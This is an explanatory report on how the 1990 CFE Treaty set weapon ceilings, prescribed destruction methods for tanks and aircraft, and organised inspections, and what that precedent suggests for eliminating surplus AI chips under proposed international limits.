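# The CFE Treaty's Weapon Reduction Rules as a Precedent for Eliminating Surplus AI Chips

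## What did the CFE Treaty limit, and why compare it with AI chips?

The 22 members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty) in Paris on 19 November 1990. It capped five kinds of heavy weapon between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains, at the same level for each alliance. Both alliances held more tanks, armoured vehicles and guns than the caps allowed, so they agreed to destroy or convert the excess within 40 months, using methods from a fixed list, while inspectors from other states watched.

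No such cap applies to AI chips, the processors that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence models. But researchers have proposed international controls on them, and a cap below the number of existing chips would leave their owners with a surplus. The CFE Treaty is a large-scale example of states eliminating surplus expensive equipment on a schedule and under foreign inspection.

### Two blocs, one area, five categories

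NATO and the Warsaw Pact discussed force cuts in central Europe from 1973 to February 1989 without agreeing on a treaty. Negotiations on the CFE Treaty opened a month later and took about twenty months, according to a summary by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit. They mainly aimed to make a surprise attack or major offensive in Europe less likely. The negotiators therefore focused on the equipment an army needs to seize ground quickly: battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. The parties called these five categories treaty-limited equipment.

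The ceilings covered only weapons in the treaty's "area of application", the parties' land territory in Europe from the Atlantic Ocean to the Urals, including islands, so a tank in Kansas or Siberia did not count. Within this area, each bloc could keep 20,000 battle tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters.

Within these totals, each bloc could keep only 16,500 tanks and 17,000 artillery pieces in active units and had to hold the rest in designated storage sites. No state could have more than roughly a third of the weapons in the area, which mattered most for the Soviet Union. The treaty also limited weapons in zones within the area, including its northern and southern flanks, to make encirclement harder.

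States applied the treaty provisionally from 17 July 1992, and it entered into force that November. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and withdrew in 2023, and the NATO members suspended theirs later the same year. The treaty is useful as a precedent because of the reductions its parties carried out in the 1990s.

### From a ceiling to a reduction liability

To work out how much each state had to destroy, the parties needed a baseline as well as a ceiling, so they exchanged declarations of their national holdings at signature. A party's reduction liability, the number of items it had to eliminate, was its holdings minus its ceiling. *Reduction Years*, a chapter in a history of how states carried out the treaty, gives the figures for the two groups, with the weapons of the former East Germany counted under NATO.

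| Category | Ceiling per bloc | NATO holdings | NATO liability | Eastern holdings | Eastern liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 25,091 | 5,949 | 33,191 | 13,191 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 34,453 | 4,631 | 42,949 | 12,949 |
| Artillery | 20,000 | 20,620 | 2,334 | 26,953 | 6,953 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 5,939 | 0 | 8,372 | 1,572 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,736 | 0 | 1,701 | 0 |
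| All categories | | | 12,914 | | 34,665 |

The Eastern group held 33,191 tanks and was allowed 20,000, so its reduction liability was 13,191. NATO's liabilities were larger than theLimits in the treaty required, because its members set their own ceilings for tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery slightly lower. Its liability of 5,949 tanks implies a ceiling of 19,142. Under the treaty limits alone, NATO would have had to reduce its holdings by 10,164 items instead of 12,914. Most of the 12,914 were East German equipment, which was added to NATO's holdings when Germany unified a few weeks before the signing.

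Both blocs had the same ceilings, but the Eastern states had to make nearly three quarters of the required cuts because they had started with far more weapons. The ceilings required neither bloc to scrap any helicopters and forced few cuts in combat aircraft, of which NATO could have added 861 and still complied.

A state's reduction liability was its declared holdings minus its treaty limit, so each tank missing from the declaration was one fewer to destroy. The Soviet Union had moved more than 57,000 pieces of equipment out of the treaty's area of application before signature, and the dispute over them stalled ratification.

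When the Soviet Union collapsed at the end of 1991, eight successor states had to divide its share among themselves, because the treaty made individual states, not blocs, responsible for carrying it out. They agreed on a division at Tashkent in May 1992, but the reduction liabilities they declared that December fell short of the original Soviet figure by 1,789 tanks and 819 armoured combat vehicles. *Reduction Years* traces much of the gap to the wars in the Caucasus and Moldova. Irregular forces held some of the vehicles, fighting had wrecked others, and departing Russian troops had left behind equipment fit only for scrap. No government would claim any of it. Armenia and Azerbaijan wanted credit for vehicles lost in combat, which the treaty did not allow. Two years of talks in the Joint Consultative Group, the parties' standing body for disputes, cut the tank shortfall to 539, while the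 shortfall in armoured combat vehicles stood at 1,394.

### What an AI chip is

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the large amount of parallel arithmetic that AI models require. The research group Epoch AI publishes much of the public data on these chips. Its *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) lists Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell lines, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium as leading examples. Nvidia's H100, a Hopper chip from 2022, cost about $34,000 at release. An AI chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, about as much as a microwave oven.

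An AI chip is a package of several parts. One or more pieces of silicon, called logic dies, do the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside them supply data fast enough to keep them busy. An advanced packaging step joins the dies and memory. Epoch AI treats dies, memory and packaging as separate inputs, each with its own supply and demand. The memory is the most expensive component. Three companies make most of it, and in late 2025 it was perhaps the tightest constraint on chip production. A retired chip may therefore still contain parts worth selling.

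Training a large model takes thousands of chips at once. Manufacturers mount several of them, often eight, in a server, which is a single computer in a metal chassis. Operators stack servers in racks, which are cabinets roughly the height of a person, and fill data centres with rows of racks. The links and switches that carry data between chips, called the interconnect, let them all work on one task. In some designs the whole rack works as a single computer. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, for example, connects 72 chips in one cabinet.

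CFE inspectors counted an old tank the same as a new one. A simple count of chips would mean much less, because performance differs so much between generations. According to Epoch AI's figures, an H100 cost six times as much as Nvidia's 2016 flagship and did seventeen times as much computation per dollar, which makes it about a hundred times as powerful.

Analysts therefore convert chips into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of an H100 and multiplies the result by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, for example, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The measure relies on on-paper specifications, and real performance can differ. An agreement that used it would also give owners a reason to dispute each model's conversion rate, whereas counting tanks gave no such reason.

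### How many chips there are

The five largest chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. That figure counts old and new models equally and includes some chips that had been delivered but not yet installed.

The world total in H100-equivalents has to be worked out from other figures. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents of computing power were smuggled into China through 2025. That would be about a third of China's total, which would put the total at about 2 million. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a running list of findings, puts China's share of the computing power sold since 2022 at about 10%, so the world total would be around 20 million H100-equivalents. This is only a rough estimate because every figure used is rounded.

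The stock of AI chips, measured in H100-equivalents, tripled in 2025 by Epoch AI's estimate. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that computing capacity rose 2.6-fold over a year. At that pace, a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 would have passed 30 million around the middle of 2026, though this is an extrapolation and not an Epoch estimate. The computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*.

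These numbers are less certain than the CFE declarations. They come from company earnings, analysts' estimates and press reports, and most of the database's ranges span a factor of about two. The database covers only the five largest chip designers and does not explicitly account for retired chips. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. Smuggled chips are the ones a government would be least likely to declare, and perhaps least able to. The successor states of the Soviet Union had the same problem with vehicles that no one would admit to having.

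### Why a limit would create a surplus

Any ceiling below the existing stock of chips creates a surplus on the day it takes effect. A ceiling equal to the existing stock would create one soon afterwards unless production stopped.

Equal ceilings on AI chips would again require unequal cuts. According to Epoch AI, the United States has 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022, and China has about 10%. Suppose, for illustration, that the two countries had accepted equal ceilings of five million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If the world's stock was then about 20 million and those shares applied to it, the United States would have had to give up roughly nine million and China none. In 1990, the Soviet Union and its allies held the larger stock and accepted the larger cut. The treaty offers only an example, and whether the United States would do the same is a political question. The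 cut would also affect companies more than armies, since Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a full treaty text on AI chips for a coalition led by the United States and China. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who drafted it, work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards AI far beyond human ability as a threat to human survival. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require supervision of runs above 10²². It would also regulate chips so that compliance with the ban can be checked. Within 120 days, each party would have to find every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, either move it to a declared facility or declare its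 existing site, and file a register of chips by type, location and, where available, serial number. Owners would keep their property, and chips in large data centres could stay where they are, under monitoring.

The figure of 16 follows from the limits on training. With 8-bit arithmetic and chips busy half the time, each H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so sixteen do about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. Someone with an undeclared cluster of that size could cross the supervision threshold of 10²² operations in a week, but would need two years to reach the prohibited level of 10²⁴, which is impractically slow. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would break the rule by accident. The rule's main weakness at this scale is enforcement. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, are unsure about 1,000, and expect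 difficulty below 100.

The draft sets no ceiling on the total number of chips, so it creates no reduction liability of the CFE kind. Scher and colleagues regard gathering chips into monitored sites as the only feasible course at present "short of physically destroying all existing stockpiles of AI chips", because today's chips lack the security features needed for reliable remote supervision. They also concede the main argument for destroying the chips, which is that a country that kept them could renounce the agreement and quickly start a forbidden project, whereas rebuilding the chips and their supply chain might take a decade or more. The CFE negotiators had a similar worry about surprise attack and responded by removing the equipment. Scher and colleagues choose the milder course so that people can keep using existing AI models, and they rely on verification and the will to enforce it.

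The other place is a clause on chips that have left service. It counts broken, surplus or decommissioned chips as working ones until the coalition's technical body has certified their destruction. No party may destroy chips unsupervised, and no one may salvage components without permission. The clause leaves the approved destruction methods to an annex that does not yet exist. The CFE Treaty had such an annex, the Protocol on Reduction, which is the most useful part of that treaty as a precedent.

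### The state of proposals

No agreement in force requires any state or company to eliminate AI chips. Governments have mainly controlled who may buy them. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, though it has changed course several times. It and some allies also restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes extending this approach through a "Secure Chips Agreement", which would allow only states with a certified system of AI regulation to import the most advanced chips. Both approaches restrict access to new chips but do not remove those already installed.

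Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the START I nuclear treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention among the precedents for their chip rules. They do not list the CFE Treaty for that article. No state has yet reduced a stock of chips under any treaty, so any lessons the CFE Treaty offers for chips are inferences from its terms, its record and the nature of the hardware.

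The inference depends on three choices that the CFE negotiators made, one of which was what methods of reduction to allow. According to *Reductions*, from the same history as *Reduction Years*, states could destroy an item of any category or put it on static display, and some categories had further options, such as use as a ground target. The rules for destruction specified the damage required to particular parts but let the state choose its tools. It is an open question whether anyone could write similar rules for a chip, whose working parts are microscopic.

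The negotiators also had to set a pace for the reductions. Each state had to eliminate 25% of its excess in the first 16 months, another 35% in the following year and the last 40% in the year after that. Tanks in storage lose little of their military value over 40 months, but AI chips earn money every day they run, and newer models overtake them within a few years. An agreement on chips would need a deadline for eliminating the surplus that takes this difference into account.

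Finally, the treaty let states convert some equipment instead of destroying it. They could turn tanks and armoured vehicles into non-military machines, and could modify seven models of combat aircraft into unarmed trainers. A similar option for AI chips would spare hardware worth many billions of dollars, but it depends on whether a chip can be altered in a way that its owner cannot undo and that leaves it useful for something else.

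## What made a weapon count as destroyed?

Most arms control agreements limit the weapons a state may deploy and let the state decide what happens to the rest. Kopte, Renner and Wilke (1996) name the CFE Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention as exceptions, because both set rules on how states may destroy their surplus. The CFE rules are in the *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reduction of Conventional Armaments and Equipment* (1990), or Protocol on Reduction. For each category of weapon, it lists what a state had to do to a weapon before the state could stop counting it.

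### A general test and a fixed list

A state had to reduce its surplus weapons "so as to preclude their further use or restoration for military purposes". *Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (Houser, 1990) reproduces NATO's draft of April 1990, which already aimed to "preclude the possibility of restoration". For tanks, the draft named cutting as the only method and left the procedure to be written later.

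On its own, this test would have been hard to apply. A good enough workshop can rebuild almost any machine, so a state and its suspicious neighbour could have argued over every damaged tank. The negotiators avoided this by adding a list of procedures and agreeing that any one of them was sufficient. A state that had made the listed cuts to a tank could remove it from its count without also proving that it was beyond repair.

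The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis* of the protocol calls the general test a critical provision, particularly where there were questions about whether a state had followed the detailed steps. New methods also had to meet this test. Any party could propose one, but the Joint Consultative Group had to approve it, which guarded against methods that did too little damage. Some states with large reduction liabilities had asked for the option to propose new methods because they expected the agreed ones to be a burden.

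The protocol let each state choose its tools, so each could work with the equipment and labour it had. The US analysis gives the example that a state could use TNT or plastic explosive, as long as the result met the standard.

### Which parts a state had to present

States carried out most reductions at declared reduction sites that were open to foreign inspectors. For each kind of weapon, the Protocol on Reduction listed the parts that had to be present. For a tank, these were the hull, the turret and the main gun, including the breech and the pivots that hold the gun. The same parts were required for an armoured combat vehicle if it had them, though the state could keep any machine gun under 20 millimetres. For a towed gun, the required parts were the tube, the breech, the cradle that carries the tube and the trails, which are the legs that brace the gun against the ground. For a combat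 aircraft, only the fuselage was required.

According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis*, the negotiators chose the parts whose destruction would leave a weapon unable to do its military job. They also wanted to keep those parts from going into new weapons. A state could salvage everything else. For example, it could use a surplus tank's engine, tracks and radios as spares for the tanks it kept. Bargaining also shaped the list. An aircraft cannot fly without wings, but the protocol did not require their destruction because several states insisted on the right to salvage them.

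The named parts had to arrive as a "complete assembly". A tank could come without its engine, but its hull, turret and gun had to be joined. Without this rule, a state could have collected a hull from one scrapyard and a turret from another, presented them as a dismantled tank, and kept a working tank it was supposed to destroy. Disputes over incomplete tanks still arose later.

### Cutting up a tank

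Most states destroyed their surplus weapons by cutting them apart, usually with torches. The *Article-by-Article Analysis* states that the aim for tanks was to remove their firepower, mobility and armour protection. The protocol set out seven steps for doing this.

Workers first removed the special equipment that operates the weapons and lifted off the turret. They then disabled the breech, the rear end of the gun, where the crew loads a shell and a heavy block closes behind it. They either welded the block to the surrounding ring in at least two places, so that nobody could open the gun to load it, or cut through one side of the ring lengthwise, so that the ring could not contain the force of a shot.

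Next they cut the gun tube in two, no more than 100 millimetres from the breech ring. This left a stub at the breech end and a long pipe with no fitting to hold it. A cut near the muzzle would have left a shorter barrel still attached to its breech.

Destroying the barrel alone would not have been enough, because armies keep spares. According to the US analysis, some artillery pieces have replaceable tubes, so a state that destroyed only the tube could mount a new one on the old breech. On a tank, workers also cut through one of the trunnions, the two pivots on which the gun tilts up and down, and its mount in the turret. Without that mount, the turret could not hold a replacement gun.

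The last two steps damaged the hull. A tank's turret sits over a round opening in the hull and turns on its rim. Workers cut two sections out of the rim, each covering at least 60 degrees of the circle and at least 200 millimetres deep. That removed at least a third of the rim, so neither the old turret nor a new one could sit and turn properly.

Finally, they cut away the part of the hull on each side that contained the opening for the final drive, the last set of gears between the engine and the track. A tank without final drives cannot move under its own power. The cut removed the armour plate around the opening, so new gears alone could not repair the tank.

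Several of the cuts go through the places where replaceable parts attach to the tank. An army can replace barrels, turrets and gears from its stores, but the gun mount, the turret rim and the openings for the final drives belong to the body of the tank. To restore them, a workshop would have to rebuild thick armour plate and machine it accurately.

### Explosives, presses and wrecking balls

The Protocol on Reduction offered three other ways to destroy a tank, and a state could choose a different one for each vehicle.

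For explosive demolition, a crew placed four charges and fired them together. One went inside the gun tube, one against the outside of the hull between the road wheels, one inside the hull on the same side, and one in the turret near the gun mounting. The blast had to crack and distort the hull and turret, split the gun tube, wreck the breech and the gun mount, and destroy at least one road wheel station. The defence minister Archie Hamilton told parliament that Britain had originally chosen this method for its surplus tanks and armoured vehicles (Hansard, 11 July 1991). But when NATO members tested it in search of a cheap and effective technique, the results were poor, and states did not adopt it.

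Deformation began with much the same work on the gun as severing did. A press then had to squeeze the hull and turret until each was at least 20% narrower. Superheating the metal before pressing it could give satisfactory results, but it was too expensive and inefficient for tanks and aircraft.

Smashing a tank required only a crane and a heavy steel ball. The operator dropped the ball until the hull had cracked in at least three places and the turret in at least one. The blows also had to disable a trunnion and its mount, visibly deform the breech ring, and visibly crack or bend the gun tube. Poland destroyed much of its surplus this way with an eight-ton ball. The hardest part was finding a surface to put the tanks on, since an ordinary pad broke up after three or four drops. The Poles developed and patented a tougher material.

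The four methods differed in how easily an outsider could confirm the result. The rules for severing gave lengths, distances and angles, which an inspector could measure. The rules for smashing used words such as "visibly", which left more to judgement. They also had no separate requirement for the final drives. The drafters seem to have assumed that a vehicle with its hull cracked in three places would not be worth putting back into use.

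### Aircraft and other weapons

The rules for combat aircraft were simpler. A state could cut the fuselage into three pieces, with one cut just in front of the cockpit and the other through the central wing section. Neither cut could follow an assembly joint, since an aircraft separated at its joints could be reassembled. Alternatively, the state could crush the whole fuselage until its height, width or length had shrunk by at least 30%.

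The same 30% rule applied to attack helicopters. A state that chose to cut them up instead had to remove the tail and the joint that held it, and ruin at least two of the points where the transmission attaches to the fuselage. It could also use explosives to break the fuselage in two where the transmission attaches.

Armoured combat vehicles with a cannon needed roughly the same cuts as a tank. Workers had to destroy less of a plain personnel carrier, mainly by cutting out the final drive openings or, on wheeled vehicles, the mountings for the front wheel gearboxes. For towed guns, they had to disable the tube and the breech, cut one of the pivots and its mounting, and divide the trails in two.

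### Small allowances

States could convert a limited number of surplus tanks and armoured vehicles into civilian machines instead of wrecking them. The protocol also contained several smaller allowances, each with a cap.

Most of the caps are percentages of the maximum holdings a state notified when it signed the treaty (its ceiling), not of its surplus or the stock it held in 1990. *Verification of the CFE Treaty* (Koulik and Kokoski, 1991) lists the national ceilings, so the caps can be converted into numbers of weapons. The table does this for the Soviet Union, which could keep 13,150 tanks and 5,150 combat aircraft, and rounds the results down.

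| Allowance | Cap for each state | Soviet tanks | Soviet combat aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destruction by accident | 1.5% of the ceiling in each category | 197 | 77 |
| Static display | 1% of the ceiling or eight items, whichever is greater | 131 | 51 |
| Ground targets | 2.5% of the ceiling for tanks and for armoured combat vehicles; 50 self-propelled guns | 328 | not allowed |
| Ground instruction | 5% of the ceiling for aircraft and for helicopters | not allowed | 257 |
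| Target drones | 200 combat aircraft | not allowed | 200 |
| Total | | 656 | 585 |

The allowances for tanks were indeed small. The 656 in the table are less than 9% of the 7,575 tanks the Soviet Union had to eliminate. The allowances for combat aircraft were proportionally much larger, and could in principle have covered 40% of the Soviet liability of 1,461 aircraft.

Because the caps depended on how many weapons a state could keep, they gave the least relief to states making deep cuts. Romania could keep 1,375 tanks and had to eliminate 1,476. Its allowances for accidents, display and ground targets totaled 67 tanks, or about 4.5% of the number it had to eliminate, roughly half the Soviet share. Basing the caps on the ceiling did have the advantage that a state could not get a larger allowance by having a larger surplus.

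Most of these weapons still had to go through a reduction site before their new use. For a tank meant for display, workers either removed the engine and transmission and damaged the mounts so that nobody could refit them, or filled the engine compartment with concrete or resin. They also welded the gun in place. A tank meant for use as a ground target needed the same damage to its breech, trunnion and final drives as one cut up for scrap. An aircraft used to train mechanics and crews on the ground might have its fuselage cut in two, or its engines removed and their mountings wrecked. The only real exception let each state keep two working examples of every type of weapon for museums.

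Different rules applied to accidents and target drones because the weapons were destroyed away from a reduction site. A state that lost a weapon in an accident had to notify the other states within seven days and send evidence within 90 days. The evidence did not have to include photographs, since aircraft often crash at sea. The accident rule applied from the day the treaty was signed, and the *Article-by-Article Analysis* notes that no other provision gave credit for weapons eliminated before the treaty took effect.

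The negotiators could not agree on a right to watch drones being shot down, so they limited each state to destroying 200 aircraft this way and required it to report each loss and provide evidence of it. A cap like this limits how much a state could gain by cheating where others cannot observe it.

### How the rules became cheaper

The complaints some negotiators had foreseen began almost at once. *Cost of TLE Reductions*, from the same history as *Reduction Years*, describes them (TLE stands for treaty-limited equipment). In August 1992, a month after states began applying the treaty, Ukraine's deputy defence minister for armaments, Ivan Oleynik, said publicly that destroying T-54 tanks cost too much. He said it cost more than 7,000 rubles to destroy a tank and more than 4,000 to destroy an armoured personnel carrier. Ukraine had to destroy 2,450 tanks and 2,222 carriers, which by his figures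 would cost more than 26 million rubles for those two groups alone.

In December 1992, Germany, Russia and Belarus joined Ukraine in asking the Joint Consultative Group to consider cheaper methods. Germany's support meant the request had backing beyond the struggling Soviet successor states.

The group discussed the matter until March. In April 1993, Russia invited the other parties to a military base outside Saint Petersburg, where army warrant officers demonstrated a lighter set of cuts. They disabled the drive on one side of a tank instead of both, and made partial cuts in the turret ring and gun barrel where the protocol required complete ones. The Russians argued that this was enough to make the tank militarily useless.

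The other states accepted the argument. The Joint Consultative Group's decision of 11 May 1993 added the lighter cuts to the list, and states could still use the original ones.

| Part of the tank | Rule of 1990 | Lighter option from May 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Gun tube | Cut in two within 100 mm of the breech ring | Cut in two within 200 mm, or cut a slot at least 150 mm long within 1,000 mm |
| Turret rim | Remove two sections of at least 60 degrees | Remove one such section |
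| Final drive openings | Cut out both | Cut out one |
| Gun pivots | Cut one trunnion and its mount | No change |
| Breech | Weld the block to the ring, or cut the ring | Weld or cut certain other parts of the breech |

The decision also relaxed the rules for explosives. Crews no longer had to put charges in prescribed places and could blow up the hull, turret and gun separately. The explosion had to destroy the engine mounting, but it no longer had to destroy a road wheel station. The decision relaxed the rules for armoured combat vehicles in similar ways and added the option of crushing them.

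Within weeks, Germany proposed feeding lightly armoured vehicles into a huge machine that people involved in the work called the "cheese slicer" or "cookie cutter". The Joint Consultative Group's decision of 29 June 1993 allowed this, provided no remaining piece measured more than 500 by 500 by 1,000 millimetres. The method was attractive because it was fast, and it did far more damage than a few torch cuts. But it could destroy the factory serial numbers that inspectors normally recorded after a reduction. So the parties gave up the right to record those numbers afterwards, and inspectors gained the right to watch the machine the whole time it ran.

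Poland asked for permission to use its wrecking ball on artillery. The 1990 rules allowed countries to smash self-propelled guns but not towed ones. *Cost of TLE Reductions* dates the approval to 1993, but the Joint Consultative Group's decision covering towed guns and mortars is dated 8 March 1994. The ball had to leave the tube visibly cracked or bent, deform the breech, and ruin the trails and the attachments of the tube. A Polish official, Colonel Stanislaw Malinowski, called the method "not very costly" but "very efficient".

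Two months later, on 24 May 1994, the Joint Consultative Group approved a separate set of lighter cuts for artillery. Workers could now cut a gun tube up to two metres from the breech ring, twenty times the original limit, or leave the tube in one piece and cut a slot in it.

On 14 July 1995, the Joint Consultative Group decided that a state could count a derelict or battle-damaged weapon as reduced if inspectors agreed that the damage was irreversible and as serious as the damage from an approved method. The decision partly granted the credit for combat losses that Armenia and Azerbaijan had sought.

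To make that judgement possible, the group described the damage by its effect. A tank's gun had to be impossible to mount or fire. Its turret had to be unable to turn, or its hull so cracked or distorted that it had no military use. It also had to be impossible to mount a final drive or the engine. An aircraft's fuselage had to be too damaged to fly. If inspectors were not convinced, the owner could damage the weapon further on the spot until they were.

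This decision was the closest the parties came to applying the general test without a list of cuts. They limited its use to 300 tanks, guns and armoured vehicles and 45 aircraft and helicopters per state, or 2% of the state's combined ceilings, whichever was greater. The wreck also had to be at a reduction site, so the decision did not help a government that could not recover wrecks from territory it did not control.

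### Was less damage still enough?

The argument for cheaper methods began because the original ones were discouraging states from destroying weapons. Wallner (1997), in *The Implementation of Conventional Arms Control Agreements*, writes that the high cost of approved methods gave states a significant incentive to export their surplus instead. An exported tank no longer counted in Europe but remained fully usable elsewhere. Cutting out one of a tank's drive openings therefore did more to reduce the number of working tanks in the world than selling it intact abroad.

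The actual cost is difficult to determine. BICC, a German research centre that studies the conversion of military resources, estimated that the whole CFE disarmament process cost no more than $1–2 billion, but warned that governments kept poor records and that most left out the pay of soldiers who did the work. For Germany, for example, BICC gives 864 million marks for 1991 to 1994, while Wallner cites an estimate of more than 100 million for the whole process.

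Selling the scrap could offset the cost of destroying weapons. According to BICC, Spain spent 610 million pesetas on its reductions between 1992 and 1994 and earned about 2 billion from the materials. The Czech Republic seems to have broken even. But Belarus, whose economy was collapsing, expected to pay $33 million to eliminate 3,758 weapons, or about $8,800 each, and later suspended its reductions over the expense.

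Lighter cuts could make a tank easier to repair. A workshop restoring a tank cut under the May 1993 rules would have to rebuild one drive opening instead of two, and a sixth of the turret rim instead of a third. As *Cost of TLE Reductions* describes it, the Saint Petersburg demonstration addressed whether such a tank could still fight, not how long a factory would need to restore it. The general test, however, covered restoration as well as use.

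The details of the May decision partly answer this worry. The lighter option still required at least one serious cut for each of the tank's main functions, so the gun could not fire, the turret could not hold a new gun or turn properly, and one track had no drive. The parties mostly gave up duplicate cuts. The concession on the gun tube mattered least, because an army could replace the tube anyway, and it was the damage to the trunnion mount that prevented it from fitting another gun. The concession on the drives mattered more, since it roughly halved the work needed to get the tank moving again.

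Even so, repairing these cut-up tanks would have been a poor way to cheat. It required heavy industrial work on old vehicles, and the repaired tanks would have counted against the ceiling again. If Russia had wanted more tanks in Europe, it could far more easily have brought back some of the intact ones that the Soviet Union had moved east of the Urals.

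## How did other states check each reduction?

Rules about where to cut a tank reassured other states only if they could confirm the cuts, so the treaty's *Protocol on Inspection* gave every party the right to inspect the others' reduction sites. The owner announced each batch of weapons in advance, and inspectors could identify the weapons before work began and examine the remains afterwards. No state had to use this right, so some batches could go uninspected.

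### From notice to scrap

Suppose a state planned to cut up 60 tanks over 60 days, starting on 1 March. It had to notify all the other parties at least 15 days earlier, by 14 February. The notice gave the reduction site's location, the start and end dates, the estimated number and type of tanks, and the method of destruction. It named the units that had given up the tanks, so other states could compare the batch with what those units had declared. It also listed the point of entry and arrival deadline for inspectors who wanted to see the tanks before they were cut up.

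The protocol called the 60 days a calendar reporting period and required each period to last between 30 and 90 days. *On-Site Inspections Under the CFE Treaty*, Harahan and Kuhn's history that includes *Reduction Years*, explains that in practice the announced periods were goals, and other states did not hold the owner to them.

A foreign team gave at least 96 hours' notice of its arrival. It could have up to nine members, who could bring cameras, tape measures and laptops. At the opening inspection, they copied each tank's factory serial number or put their own mark on the tank. The owner had to keep a register at the site showing when work on each tank began and ended, and the inspectors checked the numbers against it.

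The inspection team could stay for the whole 60 days and watch every cut, but Harahan and Kuhn call this an impractical and unnecessary expense. Inspectors cared more about the result than the technique, and they typically left after watching the destruction of one or two items.

At the end of the period, the same team or another one carried out a closing inspection. Inspectors compared the serial numbers or marks on the severed parts with their own list or the site register, and checked that the damage met the treaty's standards. The owner had to keep the remains available for three days after the period ended, until 2 May in this example, unless inspectors finished with them sooner. It could then sell them for scrap. Within seven days of completing the batch, the owner sent all parties a second notice with the actual numbers, methods and dates.

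Each visit ended with a standard report. The host's escorts could add comments and had an hour to countersign it. If the two sides could not settle a factual question on the spot, the inspectors recorded it as an "ambiguity", along with the host's explanation and any photographs.

Inspectors used serial numbers to match each whole tank they saw on the opening visit to the wreck they saw on the closing visit. A state could not easily substitute another wreck or claim credit for the same one twice. Two short visits could cover 60 tanks without anyone watching each one being cut up. But the method worked only if the numbers survived the destruction, a condition that would also matter for chips with serial numbers. Because Germany's shredding machine could destroy the numbers, the parties relied instead on inspectors' right to watch the machine continuously.

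### Why reductions had no inspection quota

The protocol provided for four kinds of inspection, with different rules.

| Inspection | What inspectors visited | Quota | Could the host refuse? | Minimum notice of arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared site | Units and bases that a state had listed | Yes | No | 36 hours |
| Challenge | Other areas of up to 65 square kilometres | Yes | Yes | 36 hours |
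| Certification | Helicopters and trainer aircraft that a state had modified to take them out of the count | No | No | 96 hours |
| Reduction | Weapons at a reduction site | No | No | 96 hours |

The number of inspections a state had to accept at declared sites depended on how many "objects of verification" it had, meaning the units and facilities that held its treaty-limited equipment. This quota was 20% of that number in the first 120 days and 10% in each of the next three years, when most reductions took place. It returned to 20% for the 120 days after the reductions and was 15% a year after that. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection* explains that the quota was lower during the reductions because states could inspect the reductions themselves without limit.

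Inspectors needed fuller access to reductions because every reduced weapon stopped counting towards its owner's ceiling. Inspectors who skipped a tank regiment one year could visit it the next, but they could not check a tank that its owner had already sold for scrap. Open access probably also revealed less about the host's army at a reduction site than at an active base. At a base, inspectors might see how the army was organised and equipped, while at a reduction site they mostly saw old vehicles that it no longer wanted.

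Surprise also mattered less at reduction sites, because the state reducing its weapons had chosen the time and place and wanted credit for what the inspectors saw. For a declared-site inspection, by contrast, a team could wait up to 16 hours after entering the country before naming the site. The inspection could start as little as 44 hours after the first notice, which left little time to hide large numbers of weapons.

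Some reductions were less open to inspection. Other states had no right to inspect a weapon lost in an accident. When a state converted tanks into civilian vehicles, inspectors could watch the initial disabling work without limit, but the state had to accept only ten inspections a year of the finished vehicles. NATO could monitor the destruction of Soviet equipment east of the Urals only by satellite.

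Inspections went in both directions. A Russian team, for example, examined the severed guns of American M-47 tanks at Buccino, in Italy.

### How often inspectors objected

Harahan and Kuhn report that states had carried out more than 2,500 inspections of all kinds by the end of the reduction period in November 1995, with disputes in fewer than 50. Wallner, using a German government report, gives a total of 2,351 and also describes serious difficulties as isolated. The exact total is uncertain because no complete list exists for the period before June 1994. NATO's database covered inspections by its own members, but nobody systematically recorded Eastern states' inspections of one another.

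The inspections were concentrated in the early years. About 450 took place in the first four months (NATO, 1993), and the total by May 2003 was just over 3,500 (NATO, 2003).

The most detailed record of reduction inspections is American. Harahan and Kuhn count 110 US reduction missions, during which team leaders declared four ambiguities. A table in their history lists 142 US reduction inspections, perhaps because a team could visit more than one site on a trip. American inspectors also joined teams led by other NATO members, and in total took part in about 70% of the reduction inspections.

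American teams ran into more trouble at other sites than at reduction sites. During the three main reduction years, they made 51 declared-site and challenge inspections and declared seven ambiguities, about one for every seven inspections, compared with about one for every 27 reduction missions. Harahan and Kuhn report that the disputes at declared sites were about access. In Belarus, for example, escorts produced a site map that left out parts of a base and then refused to let the team into those parts. At reduction sites, hosts had little reason to keep inspectors away from the weapons, and all four American ambiguities there were about whether the weapons presented were complete.

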